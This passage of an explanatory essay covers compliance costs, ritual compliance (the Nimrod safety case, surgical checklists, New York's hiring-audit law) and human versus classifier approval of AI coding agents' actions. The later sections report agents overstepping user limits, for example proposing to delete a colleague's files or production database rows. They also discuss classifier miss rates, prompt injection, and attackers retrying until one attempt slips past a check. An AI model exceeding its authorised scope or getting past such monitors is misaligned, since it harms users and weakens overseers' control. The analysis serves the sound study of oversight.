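3. Across 337.5 million users, the total is about 334 million hours a year.
4. At €33.50 an hour, those hours are worth €11.2 billion.

The officials then reduced the €11.2 billion figure because people mostly browse in their free time. Transport planners value an hour of leisure at 30% to 70% of an after-tax wage, and on this basis the document gives a range of €3.36 billion to €5.6 billion. The lower value is right, but the upper one should be €7.8 billion, which is 70% of €11.2 billion. The document's €5.6 billion is 50%, the middle of the correct range. The error also affects the document's central estimate of €4.48 billion.

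A second slip concerns the benefit of letting people set their cookie preferences once, in the browser. The text says this would save 200 million users 198 million hours a year, worth €500 million. At the officials' rate of about €10 an hour, those hours would be worth nearly €2 billion. The accompanying table also gives €500 million, but for 50 million users.

The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. According to the document, estimates of the time per banner start at two seconds, and one source assumes five. With the other inputs unchanged, the total could be anywhere from 191 million to 478 million hours. The €33.50 is an average labour cost, which includes what employers pay on top of wages, so it is too high a base for a percentage of after-tax pay. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the cost is in the billions of euros and which inputs somebody would have to measure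 to improve the estimate.

Most of the burden of the banners falls on users, not on the companies that run them. The Commission estimates that running the banners costs €400 a year per website, or €1.64 billion in total. Even the lowest estimate of the value of users' time is twice that total, but it appears in no company's accounts. Inside a firm, the burden can likewise fall on engineers who fill in an approval form designed by the legal team.

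Pricing all hours alike also ignores that attention is worth more at some times than at others. A company in the middle of a cyberattack may have to report it under several EU laws, each with its own forms and deadlines. In one survey that the European Commission cites, 82% of organisations had to notify more than one authority. The engineers who know what happened are also trying to stop the attack, so an hour of their time that day is worth far more than an hour's pay. The European Commission's *Digital Package*, a set of questions and answers on the same proposals, predicts that a single reporting point would halve the effort for most organisations.

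### How the AI Act came to cost €31 billion

Estimating the cost of a whole law also requires guessing how many products it will cover. In the dispute over the AI Act, the cost estimates depended heavily on that guess. The 2021 figures are all based on a draft of the Act, which did not enter into force until August 2024.

Renda and colleagues started from a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks a company would have to perform under five requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. They estimated how many minutes each task would take, priced that time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of outside services and extra staff. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. They assumed that the company was not already doing any of these tasks.

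Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Mueller put the cost much higher in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He predicted that it would reach €10.9 billion a year by 2025. The €31 billion is about 17% of the €182 billion that the EU would invest in AI from 2021 to 2025 under the higher of the study's two forecasts.

CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. That alone reduces the €31 billion to €3.1 billion. Companies also do some of the required work anyway, such as checking that their systems are accurate, and deducting the cost of that work brings the study's five-year estimate to about €2.4 billion.

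CEPS is right on both points, but the €2.4 billion leaves out certification, a separate cost that the 17% never included. Adding it brings the study's total to about €4.4 billion. Mueller's figure is therefore about seven times too high by the study's estimate, rather than ten or more. The Commission's impact assessment gave even lower figures.

| Estimate | Cost per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
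| Mueller | €10.9 billion by 2025 | An overhead on all AI spending |
| Renda and colleagues | €1.45 billion in 2025 | High-risk systems, less what firms do already, plus certification |
| European Commission's original assessment | €0.2–0.6 billion | Obligations for providers of high-risk systems, plus verification |

The highest estimate is at least 18 times the lowest, although all three concern the same draft law. Mueller and CEPS disagree mainly about how many systems have to comply, and very little about what compliance costs per system.

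The reply is weaker on small firms. Mueller wrote that a typical small or mid-sized firm using a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS answered that the study had given separate figures for set-up and yearly upkeep, but the study itself adds them together, with an upper estimate of €401,450 for the first year. Mueller's mistake was to apply this total to a typical firm that uses such a system, because only firms that provide high-risk AI need a quality system, and only those that don't already have one pay the full amount.

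Some omissions lower the estimate instead. Renda and colleagues left out legal fees and the cost of waiting for certification before selling a product. Some companies told them that they might avoid high-risk products altogether, which would reduce the total cost of compliance. A low total can therefore mean either that the rules are cheap to follow or that firms have abandoned high-risk products.

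### The Commission's estimate of what it could save

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act and estimated that this would save €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of the saving comes from replacing companies' duty to make sure their staff know enough about AI with official encouragement. Nobody had costed this duty in 2021 because legislators added it later. Officials estimated the saving from replacing it at €223 million by multiplying about 222,750 companies that use AI by an assumed €1,000 each.

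The €1,000 figure is little more than a guess. In a survey of companies, 36% expected the duty to cost them between €0 and €10,000 a year, and officials reasoned that the average would be much lower because large firms were overrepresented. A modest duty on almost every firm can still cost more in total than a heavy one on a few, but the total is very sensitive to the cost per firm. If the true average were €200, the saving from this change would fall to €45 million.

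Postponing the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready accounts for another €68 million to €204 million in savings. The Commission expects compliance to cost 34% more without standards. That average also comes from a survey, in which 40% of respondents gave no figure. Companies that gave a figure expected costs to rise by roughly 57% on average, and counting the rest as expecting no increase gives the 34% average.

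The Commission was inconsistent about which savings recur. Its question-and-answer page promises "one-off savings of up to €5 billion" by 2029 from the changes to data, cybersecurity and AI rules. The staff document lists savings of about €1.3 billion a year for businesses plus about €1 billion once, which comes to about €5 billion if the changes apply for three years. Most of the savings that the page calls one-off are therefore yearly and would continue after 2029.

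### Whether forecasts of regulatory cost are usually too high

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, most of them American environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. This is a good reason to be sceptical of predictions that a new requirement will be ruinous.

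But forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of each ton of pollution avoided, were much more accurate. For the environmental and workplace agencies, they were often right, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. The forecasts of total cost were too high largely because forecasters misjudged how much effect a rule would have, for example by expecting more firms to comply than did. In those cases, the rule cost less than predicted partly because it achieved less.

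The AI Act estimates could go wrong in the same way. If only 5% of AI systems are high-risk, instead of the 10% that Renda and colleagues assumed, the total cost will be about half their forecast, but each affected company will still pay the same amount and the law will protect people from half as many systems. The evidence from older rules is therefore a better reason to doubt high estimates of the total cost than to doubt a small firm's complaint about its own costs.

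## Why controls followed only in form stop protecting

A control takes much less work if a firm produces the record and skips the check. Suppose a bank will buy the coding firm's software only if the firm reviews its agent's permissions every quarter. The bank can't watch the review, so it asks for a signed report. An engineer needs two days to work out what each permission lets the agent do, but only ten minutes to put a new date on last quarter's report, and the bank pays the same either way. A year later, a colleague who wonders whether the agent could delete the customer database finds four signed reports and doesn't check any further.

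The control fails in four steps. First, an outsider demands proof of something they cannot observe. Second, the proof is easier to produce than the protection. Third, the firm's reward depends on the proof. Fourth, people inside the firm come to believe the proof and stop checking for themselves. Through the third step the control is useless, but the fourth makes it harmful, because without the proof someone would probably have checked. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. An engineer may do a full review in the first quarter, skip the permissions that haven't changed in the second, and by the fourth sign a document she hasn't read since the spring.

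### Theories of empty compliance

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many formal structures reflect society's rules about what a proper organisation should have, more than the needs of the work. An organisation that adopts these rules, which they called "myths", gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not it becomes more efficient. To keep these benefits without disrupting the work, it "decouples" its formal structure from what staff do, so they work differently from the official procedures.

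Meyer and Rowan contrasted these organisations with ones that depend mainly on technical production. A factory that falsifies its maintenance records will soon have broken machines. A firm that neglects a control against a rare disaster gets no such warning, so its records can come to differ greatly from its practice. The theory also explains why telling staff to take the forms seriously often fails, because the organisation is still rewarded for form alone.

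Michael Power, an accounting scholar, applied a similar idea to auditors in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). As auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else, auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they examined the organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations, in turn, reshaped themselves to be easy to audit. Such an audit can reassure everyone even though nobody has looked at the thing they are worried about. A former railway inspector made much the same complaint to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety document they were auditing against was any good.

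Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, pointed out that an organisation can also follow its policy exactly and still not achieve the policy's purpose. They distinguished this gap between means and ends from the more familiar gap between policy and practice. If the coding firm's engineer spends two full days every quarter reviewing permissions that couldn't hurt anyone, she follows the policy but protects nothing. Stricter inspection can make this problem worse, because inspectors need uniform rules that are easy to check, and such rules may not suit the danger at hand.

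### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. The UK made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002 to find potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident.

The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, since 1969. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod known as XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew had a fire warning, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. The fire was in a part of the fuselage they couldn't reach. The aircraft exploded within minutes, and all 14 people on board died.

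The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Designers had created the danger in three stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases, puts the chance that no part of the aircraft failed at 50% or higher. If none did, an inspector looking for broken parts would have found nothing. To find the danger, somebody had to work out where fuel could go and what it might touch, which was the job of the safety case.

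The Nimrod safety case took almost four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review that Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, quotes. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The result contained errors that anyone who worked on the aircraft could have corrected:

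- It credited the area where the fire later started with a fire detection and suppression system. There wasn't one.
- It described the hot duct as in use only while the engines were starting. Crews used it routinely in flight to supply extra air conditioning.
- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006, the operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight.

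The hazard from the duct was on the list as number H73, but BAE Systems had left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards listed, 40% were open and 30% unclassified. According to the review's executive summary, BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left this way at the handover meetings in 2004. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without reading any of the reports. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised.

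On paper, three organisations had checked the aircraft, but all three assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as writing down what everybody knew. The 30 years were weaker evidence than they looked, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the aircraft were ageing, and the RAF had been flying them harder since the late 1990s.

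The Nimrod case closely fits the first three steps of the mechanism. The evidence for the fourth, that false confidence displaced real checking, is more circumstantial. Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team and QinetiQ were "lulled into a false sense of security", and the military manual suggests that the imaginary fire suppression system could have discouraged further thought about fire. Haddon-Cave also wrote that the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call", but it wasn't. He also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation, which took attention away from airworthiness. A shorter safety case would not have restored the engineers' time lost to those changes.

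The review proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that their writers would aim to manage risks instead of assuming safety. The armed services and their regulator would write them in-house, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would play a major role. The documents would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The review also called for an independent regulator, and the Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010. The new name does not seem to have caught on, since the military manual still calls the documents safety cases.

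Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told nuclear engineers that safety cases are "invaluable" when people use them properly. He also said that none of the staff at the Nimrod aircraft's home base had helped write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. The handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

Pennington, who chaired the inquiry into a 2005 E. coli outbreak in South Wales, saw the same pattern in a butcher's shop. The butcher's food safety plan cited quality awards he didn't have and promised to cool meat faster than is physically possible. It omitted the handling of bought-in products, which caused the outbreak. Health inspectors noticed none of this. The outbreak infected 157 people, mostly schoolchildren, and one died.

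### What surgical checklists achieve

Accident inquiries start from a disaster, so they can show how an empty control fails but not how much protection a real one would have given. Surgery has better data, because thousands of hospitals have introduced the same control, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, and they all count deaths. The team goes through some of its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are facts to confirm, such as the patient's identity, and others are topics to discuss, such as how much blood the patient might lose.

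The first trial of the surgical safety checklist, reported in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), compared 3,733 patients before eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Surgical teams' compliance with six basic safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time, rose from 33% to 66%, according to *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation* (White, Baxter and colleagues, 2018). But the trial had no comparison group, and five of the eight hospitals did not improve significantly when analysed individually.

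Ontario then adopted the checklist in a hurry. The province announced that it would publish each hospital's compliance from July 2010, and more than a third of the hospitals studied started using a checklist in a single month, April 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before they adopted a checklist with about 106,000 afterwards. Hospitals reported using a checklist in at least 98% of operations, but the death rate only fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed.

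The Ontario figures leave room for a modest benefit. The odds of dying after hospitals adopted the checklist, divided by the odds before, gave an odds ratio of 0.91, with a plausible range from 0.80 to 1.03. The checklist may have prevented as many as a fifth of the deaths, or none. The halving of deaths seen in the first trial almost certainly did not happen in Ontario.

Urbach and colleagues suggest several explanations. Teams in Ontario may have filled in the form without doing the checks. Teams in the earlier studies may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find an improvement. Nobody observed the operating rooms in Ontario, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

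Observers elsewhere have found a large gap between introducing a surgical safety checklist and carrying it out. More than 90% of Colorado hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the checklist. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), staff at ten hospitals discreetly watched 854 operations. Teams confirmed the patient and the procedure almost every time, but discussed expected blood loss in only 19% of cases and displayed essential scans in 36%. Observers reported that doctors participated actively in the checklist in 71% of operations. In 9% they wrote that most of the team paid no attention, and in 4% that the team was "just going through the motions". The paper also cites an American study in which records showed the checks due before the first cut as 100% complete, although teams had skipped most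 of the individual items or done them differently.

In Scotland, where the checklist was part of a wider patient safety programme, the results were much better than in Ontario. Ramsay and colleagues reported in 2019 that introducing the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery. Deaths fell fastest while hospitals were introducing it, and patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar trend. That comparison makes it less likely that Scottish hospitals were just improving generally, although other parts of the programme may have contributed. The checklist may have changed what surgical teams did in Scotland but only what they reported in Ontario, though neither study measured this directly.

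*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 studies and found lower mortality in 12 of them after hospitals adopted the checklist. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 12 appear to include a statistically insignificant fall in Ontario and a hospital in Auckland where outcomes had already been improving for years. The checklist probably saves lives in some hospitals, though the number of lives is uncertain and probably smaller than the first trial suggested.

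### Completed and incomplete checklists

If the benefit of a surgical checklist comes from doing the checks rather than filling in the form, patients should do better when teams complete the whole list. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) studied 25,513 adults at a Dutch hospital, where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with patients from before the change, the odds ratio for death was 0.44 for patients with a completed checklist, 1.09 for those with a partly completed one and 1.16 for those with none. The last two ratios do not differ reliably from 1.

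These numbers don't prove that only real compliance saves lives, because emergencies could also explain them. Teams have less time for a checklist in an emergency, and emergency patients are more likely to die anyway. Biffl and colleagues note that the Dutch teams completed fewer checklists for urgent cases and for sicker patients.

This can produce a similar pattern even if the checklist has no effect. Suppose a hospital performs 8,000 routine operations with a death rate of 1% and 2,000 urgent ones with a death rate of 10%. It then introduces a useless checklist, which teams complete in half of the routine operations and a tenth of the urgent ones.

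| Group | Operations | Deaths | Death rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the checklist | 10,000 | 280 | 2.8% | – |
| Completed checklist | 4,200 | 60 | 1.4% | 0.50 |
| Incomplete checklist | 5,800 | 220 | 3.8% | 1.37 |

The checklist seems to halve the odds of death, although it has prevented no deaths. The figure of 1.37 is a warning sign, because a half-finished form is unlikely to cause deaths.

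The Dutch researchers adjusted their figures for differences between patients. Urbach and colleagues quote more extreme ratios from the same study, 0.23 for completed checklists and 1.57 for missing ones, which are probably the unadjusted figures. If so, differences between patients explained a good part of the original gap, and differences that the hospital didn't record may explain more of it. A patient's decline could also cause an incomplete checklist, because the last part comes at the end of the operation, when the team may be busy trying to save a dying patient. The Dutch study therefore supports the idea that completing the checks matters, but the true effect is probably smaller than 0.44 implies.

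Completion is also hard to measure from paperwork. Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, examined the charts of 103 operations in a Vienna hospital department. The form was present in 93% of them, but every box was ticked in only 22%, so a manager could truthfully report either figure as the compliance rate. An empty box may mean nobody made the check, or somebody made it and forgot to tick. Bekos and colleagues think it highly unlikely that teams ticked boxes for checks they hadn't made, but the American study of the 100% record suggests that this does happen.

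People who do part of a checklist don't necessarily do the rest. White and colleagues trained staff at 21 hospitals in Madagascar and surveyed them three to four months later. Staff who reported using the checklist more were also more likely to report counting surgical instruments, but the researchers found no clear link with the other safety steps, such as assessing the risk of blood loss. The analysis used self-reports from 103 people, so it could easily have missed weaker links.

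### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is an early test of compulsory auditing in AI governance. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The auditor calculates the rate at which a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

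In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide whether theirs do. So an employer with no report might be violating the law, might have decided that it doesn't apply, or might not use such a tool. An outsider cannot tell which, and the researchers called this situation "null compliance".

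The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department responsible. The department relied mainly on complaints. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Most employers didn't do what Local Law 144 required, so for them it wasn't an empty ritual, though people who think AI governance is already excessive might cite it as one. The difference matters because more enforcement helps with noncompliance but can aggravate the problems of over-governance.

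| Problem | Example | Effect of enforcing the paperwork more strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance: no check and no record | An employer whose tool the law covers publishes no audit | Probably helps |
| A record without the check | A surgical team ticks the boxes while nobody listens, or an engineer approves an AI agent's actions unread | Produces more records, and perhaps more false confidence |
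| A real check that doesn't serve its purpose | An employer commissions an honest bias audit and ignores the result | Adds cost without protection |

The last row describes a risk for employers who did obey the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to change a tool that does badly. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a published ratio of 0.5 could embarrass an employer or help a rejected applicant in court. An audit with no such consequences would be a good example of Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends.

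### When a ritual is worth keeping

Some people defend rituals because even a careless performance reminds people of a duty. A surgeon who mumbles through a checklist still acknowledges each day that the team should talk before operating. Biffl and colleagues argue along these lines that discussing blood loss before a routine hernia repair may seem pointless, but it gets people used to speaking up, which they may need to do in a harder case. Urbach and colleagues accept that the checklist may improve teamwork, but point out that any such benefit did not lead to better results for patients in Ontario.

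The defence works best when somebody present can use the form to insist on the real check. A junior nurse who would hesitate to question a surgeon can point to the next item on the list. Hardly anyone at the base knew about the Nimrod safety case, so it could not work this way. A mechanic who had mopped up leaking fuel had no chance to dispute the figure of one leak in a million flying hours.

The form must also be able to show that something is missing. Vienna's half-empty checklists are embarrassing, but the hospital can use them to see where to look for problems, which it couldn't do with a record of 98% or 100% completion. If a hospital punishes nurses for empty boxes, they will soon fill them in whether or not they have done the checks. Nobody should relax another safeguard because the form exists, as the coding firm would if it gave its agent more power because of four copied reports.

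Local Law 144 meets part of this standard. Because employers have to publish their audits, students with no special access could look for them and report how few there were. If employers only had to file audits privately, the public might never have known. But an employer that publishes nothing can still say the law doesn't cover its tool. Compliance would be easier to check if such employers had to publish a statement explaining why.

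## Human approval of AI agents' actions

Most coding agents can ask for permission before they do anything risky, and many people give it without reading the request. For a long time, Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked by default before running a command or changing a file, and showed the user the text of the command or change. The user could allow the action, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind.

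In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an alternative in which a classifier, a second AI model, decides in the user's place whether actions are safe. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites, go through a quick check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case and makes the final decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to talk it into approving an action. A blocked agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

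Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic justified the change mainly with evidence that people are bad at approving actions.

### Why attention fades

If ten of the coding agent's 100,000 yearly actions are dangerous, an engineer who reviews them all will see a dangerous one about every 25 working days, after some 10,000 harmless ones. Approving is nearly always the right answer, and it lets her get back to her own work. If she approves something dangerous, she may not find out for weeks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also points out that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. The result is usually called approval fatigue.

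The prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had let every action run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Automatic approvers have the same difficulty. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that they judge better when they see an action's effects as well as its text. Even careful reviewers often disagree. When reviewers rated the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

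Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem much less likely than others to approve agents' actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to mean much. The habit was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and the gap persisted after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the results give little reason to expect that warnings will fix the problem.

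### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct test of human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Engineers call this a seeded fault, a harmless imitation of a failure used to check whether a control catches it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

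The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It missed six that the testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and a person would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the two failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they refused six. Commands that got past the classifier were evidently harder for people to catch too, so adding a person as a second check helps even less than would be expected from the 13.6% rate.

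Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who clicked through prompts fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even near the start. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

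### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

That last possibility is a serious weakness of the study. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer whose database was at stake might look harder. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The prompts were in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were suspect, so refusing never became unusual. Approving some of the seven may not have been a mistake, since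 a traveller might want a lounge pass.

Reducing the number of prompts did not help by itself. In another group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, and people reviewed only the remaining ten, which included all seven suspect ones. They blocked 53.9% of the suspect actions.

The seeded commands in Anthropic's study were also all clearly dangerous on their face, which should make them the easiest for a classifier to catch. In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. In the same tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would mean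 one or two false stops a day for the coding firm.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined misjudged consent more closely in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code and two rival agents tasks with vague limits, such as deleting old files without being told whose. The agents sometimes proposed deleting a colleague's files. The products' automatic checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the intended limits. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such actions, then 10 and 16 when the researchers submitted the same actions twice more.

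That was a harsh test, because 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up. A checker could hardly have known the rule, but the person who made the request often would. The August study could not measure this advantage of asking the user, because people can recognize a clearly dangerous command without knowing the user's private intentions.

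Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, another Anthropic publication, advertises that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Still, Anthropic published the unflattering 17% figure and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Developers' detection rate on their own projects is uncertain and may well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times that figure to match the classifier on commands like these.

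### What users do in practice

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the March account. The approval rate alone does not show whether users review the prompts carefully, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve at least 97% of requests if at least 97% were harmless.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have used that setting or turned off prompts for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from earlier Anthropic data that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Some experienced users have probably changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising, since Wu and colleagues cite evidence that experienced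 users also interrupt the agent more.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) puts much of the blame on the products, which often offer only one alternative to constant prompts: an automatic reviewer over which users have little control. Constant prompts can leave people less safe than a lighter safeguard would, because those who switch them off lose their protection in the rare case that matters.

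Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones.

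Users chose their own mode, however, and they may choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every step by hand on production systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people check as well as the classifier.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the monitoring had flagged, hypothetically, 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious harm would have turned up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Without the real flagging rates, the comparison can't show which mode is safer. The experiment with seeded commands is much better evidence.

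### The remaining 11%

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He objects that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries less about an agent's accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

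An average miss rate is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can keep trying and look for the cases that fail. Even if misses were random, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of getting at least one past a check that misses 11%. But a person who misses 86% would probably approve the first attempt, so Willison's objection doesn't justify going back to approval prompts. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on any approver.

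Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against attacks. None of the 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times, succeeded against any of three Claude models. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only about once in a thousand attempts even with permission checks off. Nearly all of the resistance therefore came from the models, and the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds. The attacks were also tuned against an older model. In a separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Willison asked for more independent confirmation, which is reasonable because Anthropic sells the product and paid for the main test.

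### Asking fewer and larger questions

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions, so they are evidently able to say no to an agent. A plan comes up rarely, it describes the work in terms of what the user wants, and rejecting a bad one can save hours. Developers described similar priorities when Wu and colleagues asked them why they stepped in. Of those surveyed, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky command.

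This suggests that a firm could use the engineer's attention better. At five seconds each, the coding firm's 400 daily approvals take 33 minutes. In that time, the engineer could review ten plans for more than three minutes each. Some products already work similarly. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

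But the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans. Many of the rejected plans were presumably unwelcome rather than dangerous, and Anthropic's study didn't show its testers any dangerous plans. A sensible plan can also lead to a dangerous command that wasn't in the plan.

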